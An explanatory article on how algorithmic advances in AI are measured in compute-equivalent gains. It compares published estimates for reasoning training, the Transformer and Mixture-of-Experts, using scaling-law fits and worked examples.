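# Was reasoning training a larger algorithmic advance than the Transformer and Mixture-of-Experts? How gains in AI are measured and compared

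## What does it mean to measure an AI advance in compute?

AI systems improve for two broad reasons: developers train them with more computation, and researchers find methods that get more out of the same computation. Computation is fairly easy to count, but methods have no natural unit, so researchers usually measure a new method by how much more computation an older one would have needed to do as well.

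In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, applied this measure in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* to reasoning training, the technique behind models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They estimated that it was worth roughly a tenfold increase in training compute on three tests of science and mathematics questions. On those tests, they thought, it may well have been a bigger advance than either the Transformer or Mixture-of-Experts. The Transformer is the design underlying nearly all of today's large language models, and Mixture-of-Experts is a later modification of it. Whether the comparison holds depends a good deal on what a unit of compute can measure.

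### Compute, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Training sets its adjustable numbers, called parameters. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that "compute" can also mean the rate at which a processor works, or the chips themselves.

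For most language models, training compute C is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains the factor of six. Running the model forward over one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, bringing the total to about 6N per token. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The formula leaves out some smaller terms, including computation that grows with the length of text the model handles at once.

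Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The usual version, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a body of text. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 10% gives 2.30. Lower is better, but loss cannot reach zero, because even a perfect predictor could not know every word a writer will choose. Researchers call the loss that a perfect predictor would still have the irreducible loss.

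A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to compute, model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell as a power of training compute across eight orders of magnitude. Their exponent was about 0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11%. Later studies often write the law as L = E + A·C^(−α), where L is the loss, C is compute, E is the irreducible loss, A sets the height of the curve and α sets its steepness. On logarithmic axes, L − E plotted against compute is a straight line. A new method can lower that line, change its slope, or do both.

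### The three advances

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. The result is a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, explains that a base model continues the user's text instead of answering it. Given a quiz question, it may well produce another, since quiz questions often come in lists. Post-training covers everything developers do to the model afterwards, including tuning on pairs of answers that people have ranked and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the outcome, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests.

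The Transformer and Mixture-of-Experts both change the network used in pre-training. Before 2017, the standard network for language modelling was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which processes text one token at a time and carries information forward in a memory of fixed size. The Transformer, introduced by Ashish Vaswani and colleagues in 2017, replaces that memory with attention, an operation that connects each token directly to all earlier tokens in the context (the text available to the model). During training, the hardware can therefore process all the tokens in a passage in parallel.

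In an ordinary, or dense, Transformer, every token passes through all the parameters. Mixture-of-Experts (MoE) replaces some of the layers with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Only the parameters a token passes through, called the active parameters, count as N in the rule above. A model with 100 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, uses about as much compute per token as a dense model with 10 billion.

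Reasoning training is part of post-training, and Ho and Berg describe o1's as fine-tuning on worked examples of reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning. The resulting model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer, so it uses more compute to answer a question (test-time compute). Researchers can judge an architecture by its pre-training loss, but that loss is a poor measure of a technique meant to get hard problems right, so Ho and Berg used benchmark scores. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues more generally that nobody values low pre-training loss for its own sake, and that it is only one route to better performance on tasks.

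### Reading a gain off a curve

The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of an innovation is the factor by which training compute would have to be multiplied to reach the same performance without it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term, though the idea is older.

Suppose an old method scores 50% on a test after 10²⁴ FLOP of training, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 percentage points. A new method scores 57% with the same compute. The CEG is the factor by which the old method's compute would have to increase to match that score. Gaining 7 points would take 10⁰·⁷, or about 5, times as much compute. The old method would therefore need about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the CEG is about 5.

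| Training compute (FLOP) | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²³ | 43% | 50% |
| 10²⁴ | 50% | 57% |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | 57% | 64% |

The old method matches each of the new method's scores one row further down, where it uses five times as much compute. On a graph, the new method's curve is the old one shifted left by a factor of five.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates two effects of this shift. In the example, the access effect lets a developer with 2 × 10²³ FLOP reach the 50% that used to require 10²⁴, and the performance effect moves a developer who already had 10²⁴ FLOP up to 57%. Better methods thus help smaller developers reach earlier results while also moving the best-funded developers further ahead.

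Effective compute is actual training compute multiplied by the CEG of the methods used. The new model in the example has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used the idea to combine two trends. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, while the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image recognition fell by a factor of 25. Multiplying the two, they estimated a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They considered this estimate more speculative than the rest of the paper, since it applies an efficiency gain from one image task to the largest AI experiments in general.

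An effective-compute figure means little without a reference model and a performance measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives both in its example of four times the effective compute of GPT-4, as judged by test loss. Changing either one changes the figure. Some economists use the term differently. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, applies it to the research labour that a stock of chips can supply by running AI models, rather than to training compute.

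The multiplier also depends on how quickly the old method improves with compute. If the old method in the example had gained only 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, the same 7-point improvement would have given a CEG of about 25. Almost any other improvement will therefore show a large gain on a test where extra pre-training helps little. The fitted curve can also distort the result, even when the data are clean. *LeRoPE* (2026), which tests a small change to the way Transformers encode word order, fitted the old method's curve under a range of assumptions about the irreducible loss. All the fits matched the data closely, but some implied gains below 1, which would mean the new method was worse, even though it had reached a lower loss at every scale tested.

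### When the gain depends on scale

In the table the gain is five in every row because the two curves are parallel, but this isn't guaranteed in general. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines the gain more generally, as a function of compute. For an old method and a new one, the CEG function f(C) is defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. A CEG multiplier is the value of that function at one chosen level of compute. A reported "gain of ten" is a multiplier, and it applies at other scales only if the function is constant.

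The two methods can be drawn as straight lines on a graph of reducible loss (the loss minus its irreducible part) against compute, with both axes logarithmic. If the lines are parallel, the horizontal distance between them is the same everywhere, so one number describes the gain, which is called scale-invariant. If the new method's line falls more steeply, the gain grows with compute. The lines then cross at some lower level of compute, and below that level the new method is worse.

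The algebra is short. Let the old method's reducible loss be A·C^(−α) and the new method's B·C^(−β). Setting the old loss at compute C equal to the new loss at compute C/f(C) and solving gives

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β).

When the exponents are equal, C drops out and f is constant. When β is larger than α, f grows without limit as compute increases. If α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, which are again invented values, and the two methods perform equally well at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain is 10 at 10¹⁸ FLOP, 100 at 10²⁰ and 1,000 at 10²². Someone who tested both methods only at 10¹⁸ FLOP would report a useful but unremarkable improvement.

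When the lines have different slopes, the measured gain also depends on which method's compute is the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues start from the old method's compute and calculate how much less the new one needs. Davidson and colleagues start from the new method's compute and calculate how much more the old one would need. The two calculations give the same result if the lines are parallel. In the invented case, with a starting budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the first gives a gain of about 32 and the second a gain of 1,000. Both are correct, so anyone comparing studies has to check which calculation each one used.

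*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an advance depends on compute by comparing the new method with its predecessor at a low and a high level of compute. If the improvement in performance is similar at both levels, the paper classes the advance as compute-independent. If the improvement is small or negative at the low level and large at the high one, it classes the advance as compute-dependent. Two levels are too few to determine exactly how the improvement varies with compute, but they can show that a single multiplier would be misleading.

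Many forecasts nonetheless use a single multiplier. They usually model capability as training compute multiplied by a term for the quality of the methods, and infer that term from the improvement that compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that this model is wrong for AI, because new methods so far have helped more at larger scales. Its extreme alternative assumes that better methods help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. If compute stopped growing, capability would then eventually stall, however many new methods researchers found. The evidence for this scale effect comes largely from Gundlach and colleagues, who found different scaling slopes for the LSTM and the Transformer in small experiments and extrapolated them to much larger scales.

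### What the measure leaves out

A CEG compares numbers of training operations, which some of the most useful changes in AI barely affect. Gundlach and colleagues point to normalisation methods and learning-rate schedules, whose measured efficiency gains are modest but which make training runs more stable and more likely to succeed. In an extreme case, Hernandez and Brown could not get one image-recognition network to learn at all after they removed batch normalisation. They suspected that careful initialisation would have solved the problem, but until someone finds such a fix, the multiplier can't be calculated because there is no training curve without batch normalisation to compare against.

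Average loss can also hide where an improvement lies. Kaplan and colleagues compared LSTMs and Transformers with the same data and the same context of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as the Transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. A gain computed from the average mixes these two results, so it understates the difference for users who work with long documents, where the later tokens matter most.

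Counting operations also leaves out speed on real hardware. Flash Attention, which organises the attention computation around a chip's memory, shortens training without changing the usual count of operations. Dollar costs can fall much faster than operation counts. Hernandez and Brown found a tenfold fall in the operations needed to reach one image-recognition target, while entries in a public contest cut the cost of reaching the same target from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. The cost fell partly because chips and cloud services became cheaper and partly because the entries used the chips better. The Transformer's suitability for parallel hardware is another advantage that operation counts miss. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), a model of AI automation, lists ignoring the difference between serial and parallel computation among the weaknesses of effective compute, but still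 treats the concept as useful enough to build on.

Training compute excludes the compute used to produce each answer, which is the most important omission for reasoning models. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens of working before it answers uses about twenty times as much compute as one of the same size that answers in 500. Ho and Berg report that extended reasoning multiplied the output of one Anthropic model by 10 to 20. Training compute also excludes the memory an MoE model needs to hold all its experts, including those that a given token never uses. Two innovations with the same CEG can therefore differ greatly in the compute and memory needed to run the resulting models.

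Two advances with the same CEG may also differ in how broadly they improve a model. Extra pre-training tends to improve a model at many things at once, while a post-training technique may help with only a few. Davidson and colleagues therefore warn that a CEG of 5 on one benchmark need not be worth five times the compute overall. Ho and Berg likewise limit their claim with the words "at least on these benchmarks".

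The measure works least well for abilities that the old method never reaches. If the old method's performance levels off below the new method's, no amount of compute closes the gap, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the CEG function as undefined there. Even when the old method could match the new one in principle, the number can be too large to mean much. Hernandez and Brown suggest that an early game-playing system, simply scaled up, might have needed at least 1,000 times more compute to match AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. They add that the factor becomes astronomical when measured against brute-force search, and they advise looking at the whole curve instead. Ho and Berg similarly warn that when their own method gives a very large CEG, the pre-training run it implies may be purely fictional, because there is not enough text to train on.

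## How large was the gain from the Transformer?

Published estimates of the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain range from about 7 to about 350, and the fitted curves behind the highest estimate can also yield 3,600. The results differ mostly because of which older network is used as the reference algorithm and how much compute is assumed. The earlier estimates use other researchers' published results, while the most detailed one is extrapolated from new experiments on very small networks to much larger ones.

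### A regression on published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used a statistical approach in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests, WikiText (Wikipedia articles) and Penn Treebank (an older collection, mostly news). For 231 models, they had all the data the analysis needed, which was the loss, publication date, parameter count and number of training tokens.

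The analysis starts from a scaling law with separate terms for model size N and training data D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss, and A, B, α and β are constants to fit. Ho and colleagues then replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow with the publication year Y:

N_eff = N·e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D·e^(b(Y − Y₀)).

Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates at which methods improve. A model from 2020 therefore counts as larger and trained on more text than a model from 2015 with the same N and D. After trying about 90 versions of the formula, the researchers preferred one that leaves out E, which they could not estimate well from their data. In that version, better methods halve the compute needed for a given loss about every eight months.

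To isolate the Transformer's effect, Ho and colleagues multiplied the predicted loss of every Transformer in their formula by the same constant, between 0 and 1. When they fitted the formula to 103 Transformers and 127 other models, the constant lowered the predicted loss by 4.6% (95% interval 3.0% to 7.0%). They then calculated how far they could shrink a Transformer and its training data before its predicted loss rose to that of a non-Transformer. This reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), equivalent to about two years of progress if the compute needed halves every eight months.

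A 4.6% improvement is equivalent to that much compute only because, in this fit, extra compute lowers loss slowly. The two figures together imply that loss falls by about 5% for each tenfold increase in compute. On the curve that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020, a tenfold increase cuts loss by 11%, so the same 4.6% improvement would be equivalent to only about 2.6 times the compute.

The method also assumes nearly the same factor for large and small models, so it cannot reveal a gain that grows strongly with compute. The estimates of 6.6 at 10²² FLOP and 7.2 at 10²⁵ are close because of the formula, not because the data showed a steady gain. Every Transformer dates from 2017 or later, so the data offer little basis for separating the effect of the new architecture from general progress in those years. The comparison group includes newer designs as well as LSTMs. Ho and colleagues did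 not control for the length of text the models handled, and they considered experiments better suited to measuring single innovations. Ho later mentioned in an Epoch AI newsletter that another researcher, Parker Whitfill, had found a bug in the study's code, though it did not change the numbers much.

### Records from machine translation

A second kind of evidence comes from machine translation, the task on which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) first tested the Transformer. Hernandez and Brown calculated that a 2017 Transformer needed 61 times less training compute than Seq2Seq, a 2014 LSTM system, to translate equally well, and 9 times less than GNMT, the LSTM system Google introduced in 2016. The second figure is smaller because recurrent translation systems became about seven times more efficient between 2014 and 2016.

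Gundlach and colleagues write that Ho and colleagues attribute a 60-fold gain to the move from LSTMs to Transformers, but Ho and colleagues' own estimate is 7.2-fold. The confusion comes from a figure of 61 that Ho and colleagues cite from Hernandez and Brown.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* puts the gain at 20 to 50 times. The paper includes experiments on other innovations, but this range comes directly from the training compute that Vaswani and colleagues reported for their own models and competing ones. Some of those figures appear below. BLEU scores how closely a translation matches human translations, and higher is better.

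| Task | Earlier system | BLEU | Training FLOP | Transformer | BLEU | Training FLOP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | ConvS2S, single model | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3 |
| English–German | GNMT, single model | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 7 |
| English–German | ConvS2S, ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
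| English–French | GNMT, single model | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | big | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 6 |
| English–French | ConvS2S, ensemble | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | big | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 52 |

The ratios of 20 and 50 come from the two ensemble rows. An ensemble combines the predictions of several separately trained models, and here it took eight times as much compute to train as a single model of the same kind. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* describes the 20 as an English–French result, but the compute figures behind it are for English–German. On English–French, the base Transformer scored 38.1, well below the ensemble. Neither ratio measures a gain over the LSTM, because ConvS2S is a convolutional network, which reads text through sliding windows.

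The table gives ratios of 3 to 7 against single models. These are minimums, because the Transformer also translated better in every row, and a single GNMT model might have needed far more compute to match it. The ensembles come closer to the Transformer's quality, which is a fair reason to use them, but averaging several models takes a lot of compute for the improvement in score. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a summary by one of the paper's co-authors, gives a range of 10 to 50 times at large scale.

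### Training both networks side by side

Translation systems from different laboratories differ in many ways besides architecture. Gundlach and colleagues removed many of those differences by training their own LSTMs and Transformers on the same web text (the C4 dataset), split into tokens in the same way. The networks in the latest version of their paper are tiny by current standards, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and 1.6 million to 20.5 million for the LSTMs.

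The Transformer includes several refinements from after 2017. The LSTM follows a strong recipe from 2017 and has a single layer, because a second layer made it worse at every size tested. Such training is usually most sensitive to the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps used to adjust the parameters. For each architecture, the researchers tried eight learning rates at each of eleven sizes in short runs, then fitted a curve that gives the best rate for any size.

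Each model in the main experiment trained on 40 tokens per parameter, about twice the usual recommendation, so that no run would stop before the point where it made best use of its compute. Gundlach and colleagues then took the lowest loss that any run had reached at each level of compute, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the points above 10¹⁶ FLOP:

- Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2·C^(−0.093)
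- LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7·C^(−0.067)

A tenfold increase in compute thus cuts the Transformer's reducible loss by about 19% and the LSTM's by about 14%, so the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a total loss of 5.3 and 29 times as efficient at a total loss of 4.4.

The steeper slope seems to come from the Transformer itself rather than from later refinements. When the researchers replaced four components with older versions, the exponent barely changed, from 0.093 to 0.089. At small scale, those four refinements together gave only a 1.33-fold gain.

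Both loss thresholds correspond to very weak models. At a loss of 4.4, a model gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 1.2%. The LSTM may not have reached that loss in the experiment. By the published fit, it would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the largest LSTM run used only about 10¹⁷ by the 6ND rule. The factor of 29 therefore appears to depend on extending the LSTM's curve somewhat past its last data point.

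The larger figures depend on extending it much further. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at about 77 times at 2017 compute levels and 352 times at 2023 levels. Earlier versions of the paper give other numbers. One that tested LSTMs only up to 11.2 million parameters reports 6.28 and 26 times at the same two levels, and 846 times for the move to the Transformer by 2025. Articles written at that time repeat the older results. The Epoch AI newsletter, for instance, gives 6.3 and 26 times, along with a total of over 20,000 times for the Transformer and several other innovations combined.

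### From the curves to a multiplier

We can calculate the gain at any scale from the two published fits. One example is a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about the 2023 level in Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation.

With that budget, the LSTM's reducible loss is 39.7 × (1.3 × 10²²)^(−0.067), or about 1.31. The Transformer's curve reaches 1.31 at 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the gain is about 365. If the Transformer had the same budget instead, its reducible loss would be about 0.76. The LSTM would need 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that, so the gain is about 3,600.

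| Who gets 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Reducible loss | What the other network needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.31 | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | about 365 |
| Transformer | 0.76 | 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | about 3,600 |

The second answer is larger because it compares the networks at a lower loss, where the gap between their curves is wider. The first answer measures how much smaller a budget a Transformer would have needed to match a large LSTM. The second measures how much larger a budget an LSTM would have needed to match a large Transformer, which is closer to what people usually mean when they ask how much the Transformer contributed to today's models. Each tenfold increase in the budget multiplies the first answer by about 1.9 and the second by about 2.4.

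Both numbers are approximate because the published LSTM exponent, 0.067, is rounded. The unrounded value could be anywhere from 0.0665 to just under 0.0675. With the other constants unchanged, an exponent of 0.0665 gives gains of about 480 and 5,600, and one just under 0.0675 gives about 280 and 2,300.

The 365 and the published 352 describe different things, so their closeness does not confirm the published figure. The 352 is for an older Transformer whose developers divided their compute between model size and data according to advice from 2020 that later proved inefficient. Its published curve is 74.9·C^(−0.089). If that Transformer gets the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the gain over the LSTM is about 1,400. Dividing by 3.7, the paper's estimate of how much efficiency the poor allocation lost, leaves about 380. The published figure therefore seems to hold the Transformer's budget fixed, although the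 paper's formal definition of the gain starts from the older method's compute.

### How far the curves can be trusted

The largest LSTM in the experiments used about 10¹⁷ FLOP. To estimate the gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, one has to assume that the LSTM's curve stays straight for another five orders of magnitude. For the answer of 3,600, it has to stay straight for more than eight orders of magnitude. In the Epoch AI newsletter, Ho describes the paper as "heroically extrapolating". He notes that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale, and attributes the small experiments to a shortage of compute. The final runs took three days on eight graphics processors of a 2017 model.

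Small errors in the slopes greatly change the estimate over such distances. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by raising and lowering the gap between the two exponents, 0.026, by 25%. Their original estimate of all progress since the LSTM was 3,360-fold at 2023 compute, with most of it coming from the Transformer. When they changed the slope but held the curve to its measured value at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the estimate ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they changed the exponent and left the coefficient alone, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The narrower range is more informative, since the wider one includes curves that miss the losses measured in the experiments. Varying the assumed irreducible loss between 1.6 and 2.2 had much less effect.

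The statistical uncertainty in each exponent is at most 0.001, but that covers only the scatter of the points around the line. The researchers expect tuning and data to matter more, so the gap could still be off by 25%. The paper's revisions support this, since its estimate of total progress by 2023 fell by about half, from 6,930 to 3,360, between the earlier version and the latest one.

The most important of these doubts is probably how well the LSTM was tuned. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was normally used to train LSTMs in 2017, when training sets were small. Turning it off lowered one test LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. This improvement is about as large as the gap between the fitted curves for the LSTM and the Transformer at 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is 0.56. The researchers found this problem, but they warned in the earlier version that others might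 remain, because there is very little work on scaling LSTMs, while the field has spent years learning to scale Transformers.

The LSTM recipe uses a single layer at every size, and nobody knows whether one layer would still be best for an LSTM a thousand times larger. It also passes training corrections back through only 32 tokens at a time, which makes it harder to learn connections over longer stretches of text. If either choice holds back large LSTMs more than small ones, the measured slope is too shallow and the extrapolated gain is too high.

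All the sequences were 128 tokens long, about a paragraph. Longer sequences would have two opposite effects on the result. They should increase the Transformer's advantage, because Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs fall behind mainly on later tokens. But the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the sequence length, while the compute for a recurrent layer grows only in proportion to it. Attention takes little compute at 128 tokens, but at many thousands it takes a large share of the total, which reduces the gain.

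Earlier studies disagree on whether architecture changes the slope. Gundlach and colleagues cite Droppo and Elibol (2021), who found steeper scaling for Transformers than for LSTMs in speech modelling, and two other studies in which exponents differed little between architectures. Their own experiments are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage over a 2017-style LSTM grows between about 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ FLOP. The translation records, which reach 10¹⁹ FLOP and beyond, are consistent with gains anywhere from single digits to several dozen. Estimates for larger compute budgets rest only on the extrapolation.

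### What if recurrent networks had kept improving?

All these estimates compare the Transformer with older networks largely as they stood around 2017. Without the Transformer, researchers would presumably have kept improving recurrent networks, so an LSTM from 2017 is a poor guide to what they would have been using by 2023. Recent work gives some idea of how much better a recurrent network can be.

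In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared Transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that can process all the tokens of a training passage in parallel. They trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. This range includes the 2023 compute level that Gundlach and colleagues could reach only by extrapolation. Both kinds of model had the same training recipe and data, and most runs used sequences of 8,192 tokens. xLSTM reached a lower loss than the Transformer at every level of compute, so the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain over this recurrent network is less than 1.

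The slopes were also close. At 22 tokens per parameter, the exponent was 0.050 for the Transformer and 0.047 for xLSTM, a difference of 6%. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the LSTM's exponent was 28% below the Transformer's. The two gaps are only loosely comparable because Beck and colleagues did not subtract an irreducible loss before fitting these curves. The Transformer's slightly steeper slope could eventually let it catch up with xLSTM, but it had not by the end of the measured range.

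Much of xLSTM's advantage comes from the amount of compute that attention requires. When each model was the best size for its compute budget, Transformers and xLSTMs with the same number of parameters reached similar losses. But the recurrent layers needed less compute, so the same budget could train a larger xLSTM. The advantage grew with sequence length for the same reason.

The comparison calls for some caution because several of the researchers also developed xLSTM, and their Transformer follows the 2023 design of Llama 2, without later changes that reduce the compute that attention needs. They measured only loss, which may not reflect how well a network with a fixed-size memory can retrieve details from a long document. xLSTM also appeared seven years after the Transformer and alternates its recurrent layers with feed-forward layers, as a Transformer does with its attention layers, so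 it isn't simply what the LSTM would have become on its own.

*ParaRNN* (2025) gives a second comparison, using networks modelled on the LSTM and its simpler relative, the GRU. The paper introduces a way to train such networks in parallel and applies it to models of up to 7 billion parameters. On common benchmarks, these networks were competitive with Transformers of the same size and often better.

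A GRU-style network predicted less well than a Transformer, at least at the smallest size. With 406 million parameters, it reached a perplexity of 18.56, against 17.00 for a Transformer with 412 million. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the losses differ by about 0.09. Both models trained on 10.5 billion tokens, which took about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the 6ND rule. At that budget, the LSTM's loss on Gundlach and colleagues' curves is 0.64 higher than the Transformer's. On their Transformer curve, lowering the loss by 0.64 takes about 64 times as much compute, while lowering it by 0.09 takes about twice as much. The two studies used different training set-ups, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the large gap in the extrapolation reflects how people built and trained LSTMs in 2017, and that replacing recurrence with attention accounts for a much smaller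 part.

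## How large was the gain from Mixture-of-Experts?

Estimates of the compute-equivalent gain from Mixture-of-Experts (MoE) run from less than 2x to more than 40x. The spread comes mainly from how sparse the MoE is, how well the researchers tuned the dense models, and which resources both models must have in equal amounts. The gain should still be easier to measure than the Transformer's, because MoE's reference algorithm, the dense Transformer, is still in use, and researchers can train both kinds of model on the same data. To measure the Transformer's gain, they have to guess how an abandoned network would have performed at today's scale.

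### Inside an MoE layer

A Transformer alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. In an MoE model, MoE layers replace most or all of the feed-forward layers, and each expert is a smaller feed-forward network.

A token reaches the layer as a list of numbers, x. The steps below follow a common design, with the scoring and balancing rule that Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, describe:

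1. The router gives each expert i a score between 0 and 1, s_i = σ(w_i · x). Here w_i is a list of learned numbers for that expert, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
2. The router adds a balancing term b_i to each score and picks the K experts with the highest totals.
3. Each chosen expert processes x and produces an output E_i(x).
4. The layer adds up these outputs, weighted by the original scores.

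With both sums running over the K chosen experts, the result is

y = Σ g_i · E_i(x), where g_i = s_i / Σ s_j.

Suppose four experts score 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3, the balancing terms are zero and K is 2. The first and third experts process the token, with weights of 0.57 and 0.43.

Without balancing, a router tends to favour the experts that improve first. These then get more training and improve further, while others go unused. The balancing term counteracts this by rising for underused experts and falling for overloaded ones. If the fourth expert's term rose to 0.4, its total of 0.7 would exceed the third expert's 0.6, and the fourth expert would process the token instead. Other designs add a penalty for uneven use to the training loss, or have each expert select an equal number of tokens. Many models also include a shared expert that processes every token.

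The size of the gain depends mostly on two numbers, the activation ratio and the granularity. The activation ratio is the share of experts that process each token, so a sparser model has a lower ratio. Granularity is how finely the designers divide the experts. Splitting every expert in two and picking twice as many gives the router more combinations to choose from, while leaving the compute per token almost unchanged.

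### Counting parameters and compute

The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has 61 layers, 58 of them MoE layers. Each MoE layer has one shared expert and 192 others, of which the router picks 8. Each expert consists of three 6,144-by-1,792 matrices, or about 33 million parameters.

| Component | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) |
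|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 367.8 | 15.3 |
| Shared experts | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Attention | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Ordinary feed-forward layers (the first three) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Routers | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| All | 376.1 | 23.6 |

The count leaves out 3.1 billion parameters that convert tokens into lists of numbers and back. Pre-training used 15.1 trillion tokens and took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule, with N as the active parameters (6 × 23.6 × 10⁹ × 15.1 × 10¹²). A dense model with 376 billion parameters would have needed 16 times as much compute to process the same text.

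Other recent models are sparser. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 1 trillion total parameters and 32 billion active ones, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens with about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model card *Kimi K3* describes its successor, which has 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, and routes each token to 16 of 896 experts.

A Mixture-of-Experts model with 376 billion parameters, 23.6 billion of them active, should perform better than a dense model with 23.6 billion parameters and probably worse than one with 376 billion. The compute-equivalent gain depends on where its performance falls between the two, which can't be determined from either parameter count.

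### At most 2, about 7 or about 20

Gundlach and colleagues ran no MoE experiments, because routing and balancing are hard to set up and measure in very small models. They based their estimate of at most a twofold gain on five earlier studies, one of them on image recognition. One of the five reported a larger gain, but without a controlled comparison at equal compute.

Forethought disputes the figure, citing two papers with estimates of about 7 at 10²² FLOP and about 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. The papers do contain these estimates, but both are extrapolations.

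The lower one comes from Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, who trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. What they call "efficiency leverage" is the compute-equivalent gain over a dense model. First they worked out the best learning rate, batch size and split between model size and data for each compute budget, separately for dense and MoE models. Then they varied one feature of the MoE at a time, at budgets of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Their fitted formula simplifies to

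gain = (A + 0.0163)^(−p), with p = 0.0761·log₁₀C + 0.117·log₂G − 0.0167·(log₂G)² − 1.23.

A is the activation ratio, G the granularity and C the training compute. The paper does not state the bases of the logarithms, but the ones used here reproduce its results. For A = 3.1%, G = 12 and C = 10²² FLOP, p is 0.649 and the gain is 0.0473^(−0.649), or 7.2. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the same design gives a gain of 4.6.

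Tian and colleagues tested the prediction with a larger pair of models, both trained on the same trillion tokens. The MoE had 17.5 billion total parameters, 0.855 billion of them active, and took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP to train. The dense model had 6.1 billion parameters and took about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, 7.1 times as much. Their final losses differed by about 0.01, and the MoE averaged 45.5 on a set of benchmarks, against 44.0 for the dense model. Results on individual benchmarks varied. On BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, the MoE scored 35.7 and the dense model 48.0. Still, this direct measurement used 17 times the compute of the runs the formula was based on, and the result was close to the prediction.

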